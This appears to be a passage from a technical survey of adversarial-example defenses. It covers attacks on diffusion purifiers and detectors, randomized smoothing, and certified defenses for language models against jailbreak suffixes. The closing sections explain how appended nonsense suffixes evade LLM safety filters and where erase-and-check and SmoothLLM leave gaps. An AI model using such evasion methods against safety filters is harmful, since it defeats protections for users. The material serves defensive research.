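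Kassis and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy on 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 under several of these rules, using exact gradients throughout. The base classifier differs between some rows.

| When the attack counts as successful | Attack steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One purification of the finished image gives a wrong label | 10 | 48.05% |
| Any of 20 purifications of the finished image gives a wrong label | 20 | 30.86% |
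| Any of 10 purifications gives a wrong label, checked at every attack step | 100 | 17.19% |
| The majority label of 10 purifications is wrong | 100 | 39.45% |

The widely quoted drop to 17.19% therefore comes largely from giving the attacker more chances. With a single purification, their result is slightly higher than that of Li and colleagues, who used many more attack steps.

Gradient errors also weakened some attacks. Kassis and colleagues checked earlier code for exact gradients and found several faults. Some attacks averaged too few EOT samples because the software ran them one after another. In others, rounding probably made the backward computation call the diffusion model at slightly different diffusion times from the forward one. When Wang and colleagues checked ten purifications with their code, a standard attack left 36.91% accuracy, about 20 points more than the corrected version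 did.

The two groups also disagree about how to attack a random purifier. Wang and colleagues object to averaging gradients over all random draws. They expect only some draws to be vulnerable and the rest to contribute misleading gradients, so their attack concentrates on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues argue that correct gradients make this unnecessary. Under majority voting, Wang and colleagues' method fooled only three more images out of 256 than the plain attack on DiffPure, and it did clearly worse on GDMP, a similar purifier. But when a single wrong label counted as a successful attack, it lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 10.16%, leaving 18 fewer images correctly classified than the plain attack did. Kassis and colleagues dismiss such differences as random variation, though this one is large enough to leave some doubt.

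The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the application. Wang and colleagues assume ten, as in a login system that blocks further attempts. Kassis and colleagues point out that a spammer can try as often as they like. Voting helps the defender, but each additional cleaned copy of the image requires another run of the diffusion model.

### Low-frequency changes

Voting left DiffPure with 39.45% accuracy against perturbations of at most 8/255. Kassis and colleagues then dropped this budget. Ordinary attacks tend to change neighboring pixels in different directions, and the noise that DiffPure adds easily covers such fine patterns. Their low-frequency attack instead changes whole patches of the image smoothly. The attacker passes a perturbed image through a chain of smoothing filters, with separate filter weights for every pixel, and adjusts the weights and the perturbation together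 to minimize

$$L + c\,\max\{\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')-0.05,\;0\}.$$

$L$ is low when the defended classifier gets the altered image $x'$ wrong. LPIPS, a standard measure of visual similarity, compares how a neural network responds to the two images. The second term is zero when the images are similar enough by this measure, and $c$ weights the penalty for larger differences.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 2.73% with one classifier and 3.13% with another, even though the defender took a majority vote over 128 purified copies. On ImageNet, with eight copies, accuracy was 0.00% for all three classifiers. A second team, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026, *TARO*), reports 0.0% for a version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under the same kind of attack.

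These figures aren't comparable with robust accuracy at 8/255, because the attacker may change individual pixels by more than that. They also don't show that adversarial training is better, since accuracy fell to 0.78% when Kassis and colleagues put an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure. The figures do undermine DiffPure's claim to protect against unforeseen attacks. How much they undermine it depends on whether the 0.05 limit is strict enough to keep changes unnoticeable to people. Kassis and colleagues took that limit from earlier work instead of running a new study with viewers.

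### Randomness or movement toward natural images?

Nie and colleagues describe purification as recovering the clean image. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested this by measuring the distance from the clean image before and after purification. On CIFAR-10 with PGD perturbations of 8/255, purification raised the average ℓ2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. A standard measure of visual similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The result was the same for other attacks, for random perturbations and on ImageNet.

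Purification made the adversarial images, as a group, more like clean images, but it moved each one further from its own original. Liu and Wei compared several purification methods and found no consistent link between how closely the purified images as a group matched clean images and how robust the defense was.

They next asked what causes the movement. When they purified one image repeatedly with different random noise, the directions in which it moved had an average correlation of only 0.22. The correlation was 0.93 when they kept the noise fixed and purified slightly different versions of the image. The noise had about 170 times as much effect on the result as the change in the input. But with the noise fixed, the purifier pulled neighboring images together, shrinking a cloud of images from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24.

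We can therefore think of the purifier as moving the image to a random point some distance away while shrinking the attacker's perturbation to about a quarter of its size. Liu and Wei attribute the real gain in robustness to the shrinking, and found that purifiers that shrink perturbations more are more robust. Their analysis suggests that a diffusion model mainly shrinks changes that lead away from natural images and largely preserves changes from one natural image to another. Only this part of the original explanation holds up, and attackers can still exploit the changes that the model preserves.

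They attribute the rest of the measured robustness to gradient masking that randomness causes and EOT cannot remove. Other results partly support this view. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86% when the denoising process added no fresh noise, which they took as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. When Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with exact gradients, the gap was under five points (45.83% against 41.21%), so most of the apparent benefit of random denoising had come from a weak attack.

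But randomness can also protect a classifier without any fault in the attack. Let $L(\delta,\xi)$ be the loss for a perturbation $\delta$ when the defense draws the random numbers $\xi$. Then

$$\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L(\delta,\xi)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(\delta,\xi)\Big].$$

The left side describes an attacker who must choose one perturbation before the draw, and the right side an attacker who knows the draw in advance. Suppose perturbation A works for half of all draws and perturbation B for the other half. The attacker who knows the draw always succeeds, while the other succeeds half the time, even with perfect gradients. Liu and Wei cite a test in which attackers knew the draw in advance and reduced the accuracy of diffusion purification on CIFAR-10 to 16.8%. This figure and the 45.83% measure different things, and a defender who draws fresh random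 numbers for every image can reasonably expect to keep them secret.

The protection is still limited. If the attacker can submit perturbation A ten times, the chance that all ten attempts fail is only about one in a thousand. Randomness mainly helps when the attacker has a single attempt, or when the defender has enough compute to purify the image many times and vote on the results.

### Purifiers that optimize with a diffusion model

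Some newer defenses use a diffusion model as a guide for optimizing the image instead of running the denoising process. Their loops create another opportunity for accidental gradient masking. Suppose the purifier lowers some objective $G$ by repeating

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta\,\nabla G(z_k).$$

The derivative of one such step is $I - \eta\,\nabla^2 G(z_k)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2 G$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $G$. By default, PyTorch treats the inner gradient $\nabla G(z_k)$ as a constant, which leaves only $I$. An evaluator who overlooks this default is running identity BPDA while believing the gradient is exact.

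Wesego and Rooshenas found this error in the evaluation of CLIPure, which cleans images using CLIP. The reported accuracies of its two versions at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 91.1% and 88.0%, both fell to 0.0% under AutoAttack once the gradient included the missing term. Kassis and colleagues found a similar fault in the evaluation of MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide the denoising. Without second derivatives, the attacker gets no meaningful gradient. After the correction, accuracy at 8/255 fell from 92.67% to 25.78% with majority voting over 128 copies, and to 2.73% if a single wrong copy counted as a successful attack.

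Wesego and Rooshenas designed their own defense, TARO, with this problem in mind. In each round, it denoises two copies of the current image, one with a lot of added noise and one with a little. The first result, $u_c$, keeps the overall shape but loses detail. The second, $u_f$, keeps the detail and perhaps some of the perturbation. The defense moves the image toward

$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c),$$

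and in their tests at 8/255 robust accuracy was highest at $\gamma=1.5$, which exaggerates the difference between the two. A stronger version, TARO-2-AA, adds a network trained on adversarial perturbations that judges whether the part removed from the image looks like an attack.

The results are much better than DiffPure's. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the basic version with two noise levels had 88.27% accuracy under PGD with EOT, but that attack approximated the gradient through the loop. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full loop on 128 images, the basic version had 71.09% accuracy and TARO-2-AA had 87.50%. Under the low-frequency attack, TARO-2-AA had 90.10% accuracy on 64 images in three trials.

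An accuracy of 87.50% would be almost 14 points above the best adversarially trained model on the April 2026 leaderboard, even though the base classifier has no robustness of its own. All these figures come from the designers' tests, on few images. The full-gradient test also used AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim found much weaker than PGD with EOT against random purifiers. An outside evaluator could start by running PGD with exact gradients and many EOT samples, which reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 45%.

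## Why did detectors of adversarial images fail?

A purifier has to undo the attacker's changes well enough for the classifier to label the image correctly. A detector's job looks easier, because it only has to notice that something is wrong and reject the image. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes how rejecting an image could help even without a correct label. A drone could return to base when its camera image fails the check, and an online service could identify clients who send suspicious images while they are still searching for one that fools the classifier.

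A system that rejects every image would be safe but useless, so researchers count a detector as robust on an image only if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the budget. Most detectors compute a score for each image and reject those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate, the share of clean images rejected.

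### What detectors look for

Early detectors mostly relied on one of three signals.

- A second network. The designer computes adversarial examples and trains another network, or an extra output of the classifier, to tell them from clean images. Some of these networks examine the pixels and others the classifier's internal activations.
- Statistics. One detector measures how much of an image lies along directions in which natural images hardly vary. Another estimates how close an image's activations are to those of training images with the same label.
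- Disagreement. The detector alters the image slightly, or randomly switches off some neurons, and compares the predictions. The label of a clean image usually stays the same, while that of an adversarial image often changes.

Xu and colleagues' feature squeezing method reduces the number of color levels in an image, smooths it, and rejects it if the classifier's predictions before and after differ too much. Against eleven attacks that were not designed to evade it, the detector caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false positives. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that an adaptive attacker might still succeed. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks could evade the detector when run with stronger settings.

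Adding more checks didn't solve the problem. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) studied two defenses whose components were designed to work together and a third that combined three independent defenses. An adaptive attacker fooled each component and each combination with small perturbations.

### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers who knew different amounts about the defense.

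- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks the base model alone.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the method and how the designer trained the detector, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a copy, attacks it and hopes that the perturbations transfer.

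Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, with no fixed limit on its size. They report the average ℓ2 size of these perturbations, which a useful detector should increase.

Any detector should stop the zero-knowledge attacker, but six of the ten did much worse than their designers had claimed. The original tests had often used weak attacks. For example, a network that examines the classifier's activations detected 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks on CIFAR-10. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train detected 81% of the examples from their own attack and wrongly rejected 28% of clean images.

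None of the ten detectors withstood the perfect-knowledge attacker. Five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The table shows three detectors on MNIST, where the average size of a successful perturbation without a detector was 2.05.

| Detector | Detected with zero knowledge | Attack success with perfect knowledge | Average perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
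| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 98.5% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | 98% | 100% | 2.31 |
| Disagreement when neurons switch off at random | 75% | 98% | 3.68 |

The limited-knowledge attacker did almost as well. Against the extra-class detector, perturbations computed on a copy succeeded 98% of the time with an average size of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for an attacker with the same limited access to an undefended classifier. Keeping the detector's parameters secret would therefore have helped the defender very little.

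Some detectors relied on differences specific to one dataset. On MNIST, adversarial examples stood out in the directions along which natural images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly 0 in MNIST and slightly above 0 after an attack. An attacker can avoid changing images in those directions, and the difference didn't exist on CIFAR-10. The detector that compares activations with those of training images failed on CIFAR-10 because it rated 80% of the adversarial examples as more typical than the originals.

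Randomly switching off neurons was the only defense that Carlini and Wagner didn't consider completely broken. On CIFAR-10 it raised the average perturbation an attacker needed about fivefold, to 1.1, because the change had to work for every random draw. People still couldn't see the difference, but 1.1 is more than twice the now usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so the detector would have looked considerably better under that budget.

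### Combining the two goals

The attacker can treat the classifier and the detector as one function, as with any other test-time defense. Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's score for class $i$, and let $Z_D(x)$ be the detector's score, which is positive if the detector rejects the image. For a classifier with $N$ classes, Carlini and Wagner build a function $G$ that keeps all $N$ class scores and adds one more. With $m(x)$ for the highest class score, the added score is

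$$G(x)_{N+1}=m(x)\,\big(1+Z_D(x)\big).$$

The extra class stands for "rejected". Suppose the classifier's highest score is 8, for "cat". A detector score of 0.5 gives the extra class a score of 12, so $G$ rejects the image. A detector score of −0.5 gives the extra class a score of 4, so $G$ labels the image "cat". If the classifier's highest score is positive, any image that $G$ assigns to a wrong class among the first $N$ has fooled both the classifier and the detector. An ordinary attack on $G$ can search for such an image.

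This attack failed against the random-neuron detector, which still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. That detector's score varies over several orders of magnitude, so no single constant in the attack's loss could balance it against the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner changed the loss. They fixed a number of random versions of the network and looked for an image to which all of them gave the same wrong label, which left the detector no disagreement to flag. An evaluator who stopped after the first attempt would have reported a fairly strong defense.

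Many evaluators use a simpler combination, a weighted sum:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\; L(f(x'),t)+\lambda\,g(x').$$

Here $L$ is low when the classifier $f$ gives the target label $t$, and $g$ is below 0 when the detector accepts the image. If the weight $\lambda$ is too small, the search ends with an image that the classifier mislabels with high confidence but the detector rejects. If it is too large, the image passes the detector easily but keeps its correct label. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) calls this perturbation waste, because the attacker has used perturbation budget on a condition that the image already met. The right weight isn't known in advance, and in the worst case no single value works throughout the search.

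Their first solution removes the weight. At each step, the attacker checks the current label. If it isn't $t$ yet, the step lowers $L$, and if it is, the step lowers $g$. However, the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step can undo the previous one. The second solution removes the part of the step that interferes with the other goal. When the label is still wrong for the attacker, the update uses

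$$u=\nabla L-\frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g$$

in place of $\nabla L$, and the roles are reversed once the label is $t$.

For example, take an image with two pixels, where $\nabla L=(1,0)$ and $\nabla g=(-0.8,0.6)$. A small step along $-\nabla L$ lowers the classifier's loss but raises the detector's score by 80% as much. The formula gives $u=(0.36,0.48)$, which is perpendicular to $\nabla g$. A small step along $-u$ still lowers the loss, though more slowly, and barely changes the detector's score.

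Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors that nobody had broken. They set each detector's threshold to reject 5% of clean images, and counted an attack as successful only if the image received the chosen wrong label and passed the detector. The table gives the result from the better of their two methods in each case.

| Detector | What it checks | Designers' figure, budget 0.01 | New attack, budget 0.01 | New attack, budget 0.031 |
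|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Whether activations match those of a trap planted during training | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Activations in the fully connected layers | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Disagreement with a second classifier that transforms the image | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | Differences between neighboring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

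For the last detector, Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original decision rule with a small neural network that used the same pixel statistics, so the result applies more to those statistics than to the designers' exact system. Even with thresholds that rejected half of all clean images, 62% to 98% of the attacks at the larger budget succeeded. Neither the simple alternating attack nor the orthogonal one was always better. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, the alternating attack reached 83% and the orthogonal one only 37%. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against using their method on a new defense without first checking whether it suits that defense.

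Sometimes an attacker can evade a detector without including it in the attack's objective. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) detected adversarial images by comparing the classifier's scores with and without random noise on the image, and reported that even an attacker who knew about the test couldn't evade it. According to *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Tramèr and colleagues broke the detector by making the perturbed image's scores match those of another image. The detector depends on the scores, so an image with ordinary-looking scores has a good chance of passing.

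### Recent detectors

Newer detector papers usually include an attack on the detector itself. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) detects adversarial images by looking for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Its adaptive attack uses a weighted sum, with weight λ, and BPDA for the parts that block gradients. At 5% false positives, the detector alone had a robust accuracy of 20.72% to 23.39% across the three values of λ tested. The choice of λ made little difference, but a different attack might still lower the figure. The paper also includes a gradient-free attack with 1,000 queries, but it uses only the classifier's output, so it can't show whether the detector's gradients are misleading.

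*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) adversarially trains the detector instead of the classifier. *GraphRectify* (2026) moves a detector from one network to another, and its final evaluation uses attacks on the classifier and detector together. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends reporting how often the attack fooled the classifier, because otherwise a weak attack can make the detector look strong.

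### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) gives a reason to doubt detectors in general, not only the ones already broken. He proves that anyone with a detector that is robust at distance ε can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects an input.

Given an image $\hat{x}$, the constructed classifier

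1. runs the detector and returns its label if the detector accepts $\hat{x}$;
2. otherwise searches all images within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that image;
3. guesses at random if there is no such image.

For the proof, let $x$ be a clean image with label $y$ on which the detector is robust at distance ε, and let the attacker move it to some $\hat{x}$ within ε/2. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is within ε of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may return a different image $x'$, but then

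$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon,$$

so the detector's label for $x'$ is also $y$. The constructed classifier is therefore right on every image on which the detector was robust. Error-correcting codes follow the same rule, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting every image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. Published proofs of robustness fit this factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, a classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255.

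### Implausible claims

The theorem lets an evaluator compare a detector with ordinary classifiers at half the budget, and ordinary classifiers have been tested for much longer. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Another detector's designers had tested it with an adaptive attack at a budget of 4. Their error rates implied a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, where the best classifier had 10%.

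Tramèr found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. Either the designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification, or their attacks were too weak. Most had tested only fixed attacks. Comparing the implied classifier with the best existing one can expose an implausible claim, but a claim that passes may still be false. The detector by Roth and colleagues was one of the two that passed, since it claimed 66% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 and the best classifier reached 79% at 4/255, but attackers broke it.

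The same comparison helps in judging defenses that both reject images and adapt to them. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) train on the unlabeled test images, allow rejection, and report 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including under an attack they designed for the defense. They compare this with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the same budget, which has to label every image correctly. Against the 79% at 4/255, their result is plausible but less impressive. This comparison is a rough guide, though, because Tramèr's theorem covers only models that stay fixed at inference.

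### What unlimited search could buy

The constructed classifier needs no new training data or retraining. All the extra work happens at inference, so a defender with unlimited computation could turn rejections into correct labels. The search is infeasible in practice. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine levels within ε/2, which gives up to about 10²⁹³¹ candidate images. A gradient search would be faster, but it might miss the accepted image, and the proof would no longer apply.

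The search also can't create robustness that the detector lacks. Tramèr knew of no way to use unlimited computation to build a more robust classifier from scratch, and argued that a lack of data is more likely the bottleneck. For one synthetic task, robustness provably requires more training examples, however much computation is available. Adversarially trained networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images they were trained on, so their errors on new images don't come from too little computation.

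In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that computation at inference can help a defender in some cases. They compare a defender who publishes a fixed model with one who can also compute after receiving the attacker's inputs. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct tasks with many valid answers on which the second defender withstands attackers who defeat every fixed model built with the same training budget. The proof limits the size of the published model, because otherwise the first defender could publish the whole inference procedure. They built the tasks for this proof from encryption and similar tools, so the theorem does not show that image classifiers or language models achieve the same gain.

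Tramèr's equivalence may not carry over to systems that write text, either. His classifier only has to return the label of a nearby accepted image, whereas a language model has to write a full answer to the request. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a later proof that, for some generative tasks, detecting an adversarial input is strictly harder than using extra inference time to correct the output.

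## Which test-time defenses held up, and why?

Randomized smoothing is the test-time defense with the best record. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority label, much as some of the broken defenses did, but it comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change that label. Researchers have since developed similar guarantees for language models, but these cover much less.

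### Votes, bounds and the certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$. It returns the label that $f$ gives most often when every pixel value receives random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

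Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them by sampling. To certify an image, the defender

1. classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most common label, A, as the candidate;
2. classifies 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how many get label A;
3. computes from this count a lower bound $p_A$ on the true probability of A, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high;
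4. abstains if $p_A$ is 0.5 or less, and otherwise takes $p_B=1-p_A$ as an upper bound on the probability of any other label;
5. reports label A and the radius

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, a normally distributed value is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. By the theorem, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below $R$ changes the label $g$ gives.

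Suppose σ is 0.25 and $f$ answers "cat" on 99,100 of the 100,000 copies. The lower bound $p_A$ is then about 0.99, so $p_B$ is 0.01 and

$$R=0.125\times(2.33+2.33)\approx0.58.$$

This is slightly more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. If the defender had classified only 1,000 copies and 991 had come back as "cat", the share would be the same, but the bound would drop to about 0.977 and the radius to about 0.50. Even if all 100,000 copies got the same label, the defender couldn't be sure that the true probability was 1, so the radius could be at most about 3.8σ, or 0.95 in this example.

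A defender who needs only the label can use far fewer copies. On ImageNet, certifying one image took 110 seconds, while a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. The prediction procedure returns the leading label only if its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant, and otherwise abstains. Cohen and colleagues found that, at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of clean images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this rule because the certificate protects against wrong labels but not abstentions. A perturbation slightly smaller than $R$ may bring the vote close to a tie, and the classifier will then often abstain.

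### Why a stronger attack can't lower the figure

When an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, and $f$ is known to answer A on at least a share $p_A$ of the old one. The proof looks for the function that would lose the most votes in the new cloud, among all functions that meet this condition. That function splits the space of images with a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, and it still answers A on the new cloud with probability

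$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, this worst case gives "cat" 63% of the vote after a perturbation of size 0.5, half at 0.58, and 32% at 0.7. The real network can't do worse than the worst case, so "cat" keeps its majority for every perturbation smaller than 0.58.

The proof covers every perturbation in the ball, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker finds one with white-box access, EOT with thousands of samples, or a future attack. Obfuscated gradients don't matter either, because the certificate doesn't depend on gradients. The remaining risks are the 0.1% chance of statistical error per certificate, a similarly small chance that a prediction from a few copies is wrong, and a possible bug in the code. The defender must also draw the noise after receiving the image, so that the attacker can't know it in advance.

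Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is tight. For any perturbation larger than $R$, some base classifier has the same vote shares on the original image, but its smoothed version labels the perturbed image differently. So a defender who knows only the vote shares can't certify a larger radius. The real smoothed network may well be robust to larger perturbations, so certified accuracy, the share of test images with the correct label and a large enough radius, is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

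### One denoising step before the vote

The vote is useful only if the base classifier recognizes noisy images, and an ordinary network doesn't. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on images with added noise, which lowered its accuracy on clean ones. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead cleaned each noisy copy with a publicly available diffusion model and gave the result to a standard classifier, without retraining either. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so the two models together can serve as $f$.

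The diffusion model expects a particular mix of image and noise at each time $t$, so the defender chooses the time $t^*$ at which this mix matches the noise of the vote,

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_{t^*}}{\alpha_{t^*}},$$

rescales the noisy copy to fit, and denoises it in one step. The table compares the two defenses on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues: certified accuracy (clean accuracy) | Carlini and colleagues: certified accuracy (clean accuracy) |
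|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

Part of the gain comes from the second defense's classifier, which is much larger and was trained on more data. At a radius of 3, the defense was seven or eight points behind the best earlier smoothing methods. Carlini and colleagues suggest that when an image is very noisy, the diffusion model generates new content that sometimes belongs to another class.

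The same tendency may explain why one denoising step beat the usual long process. The model has the most information about the original picture at the first step. Each later step adds fresh noise that destroys some of this information, and the model replaces it with plausible details. The result looks sharper but may show a different object. A sampler that adds no fresh noise raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from the single step's 64.0% to 73.0% at σ = 0.5, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

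Certification is slow even with a single step. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies per ImageNet image and report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. One certificate takes about eight minutes if that is the time for a whole batch, or more than four hours if it is the time for each copy.

DiffPure uses the same kind of model without a certificate, and better attacks removed much of its reported robustness. It claimed robustness to perturbations far larger than the smoothing formula could have certified. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, DiffPure's noise corresponds to a σ of about 0.17. A perturbation of 8/255 on every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than ten times that σ. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies certifies an ℓ2 radius of only 3.8σ, or about 0.6.

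### What the image certificates leave out

The certified radii are small compared with the perturbation budgets claimed for empirical defenses, especially for large images. An ImageNet picture with 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows a uniform change of only about a third of a level (out of 255) to each value. Brightening the whole picture by one level is already outside that radius. A smoothed classifier may still withstand such changes, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

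Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies robustness in the ℓ2 norm. An attacker can move an image far beyond the certified ℓ2 radius with little visible difference by shifting pixels to new positions, as StAdv does, or by rotating the image slightly. Cohen and colleagues expect that other kinds of noise could give certificates for other norms, though each would still cover only one set of changes.

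Within the ℓ2 norm, the defender has to choose the noise level σ before the attack. At σ = 0.25, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 but 0.0% at a radius of 1, because even a unanimous vote over 10,000 noisy copies of an image certifies a radius of only about 0.8. At σ = 1, they could certify some images at a radius of 3, but accuracy on clean images fell to 60.0%, from 88.6% for the classifier alone.

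### Erase-and-check

Gaussian noise doesn't work on words, and an attacker who writes a prompt has no small budget to respect. A certificate for text therefore has to describe a different set of changes. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, chose added text. A common jailbreak appends a string of nonsense to a harmful request. Their defense, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. The defender

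1. runs the filter on the whole prompt;
2. erases the last token (a word or piece of a word) and runs the filter again, and repeats this until $d$ tokens are gone;
3. rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If the attacker appended at most $d$ tokens, one of the versions the filter checks after erasing is the original harmful request. The defense therefore catches at least as many attacked requests as the filter catches plain ones. On a standard set of harmful requests, a filter built from the language model Llama 2 caught 92%, and DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the purpose, caught all 120 test prompts. The defense is certified to catch at least these shares of the same requests when an attacker adds any suffix of up to $d$ tokens, however the suffix was found. Without the erasing step, an attack that added 12 tokens cut DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

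The proof needs no noise or statistics because the defender can undo a suffix attack by trying every possible suffix length. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, an attacker can choose among 10⁸⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens, but the defender needs only 21 checks to cover them all. This advantage shrinks quickly if the attacker can put the tokens elsewhere. The table gives the number of checks for a 50-token prompt and $d=20$.

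| Where the attacker adds tokens | What the defender has to erase | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | The last 1 to 20 tokens | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | Every block of up to 20 tokens | About 800 |
| Scattered anywhere | Every set of up to 20 tokens | More than 10¹⁴ |

For scattered tokens, Kumar and colleagues tested up to $d=6$ with DistilBERT, which took 28 seconds per prompt. Each additional check could also mistakenly flag a harmless prompt. When guarding against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the defense accepted 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

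The certificate covers only tokens added to a request that the filter already recognizes as harmful. It doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, translates it or spreads it over several messages, or one who starts from the 8% of requests that Llama 2 misses. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work. The certificate also doesn't cover prompt injection, where the user's original request is harmless and the danger is in the added text.

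Kumar and colleagues offer three faster versions without certificates. At each step, one of them erases the token whose removal most increases the filter's harmfulness score. After nine steps, it detected more than 94% of attacked prompts. But the attack was computed against the filter alone, without the erasing procedure. Many designers of image defenses overestimated robustness by making the same mistake, and the 94% figure is probably too high as well.

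### Random edits and a vote

*SmoothLLM* (2023) adapts randomized smoothing to prompts. The defender makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, runs the language model on all copies and follows the majority. The method relies on nonsense suffixes being fragile. Inserting random characters equal to 10% of the suffix's length, or overwriting a stretch of that length, reduced the attack success rate to below 1%.

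SmoothLLM also has a certificate, but it depends on an assumption about the attack, namely that a suffix always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on Llama 2 and found that attack success falls gradually. For one type of edit they fitted the curve

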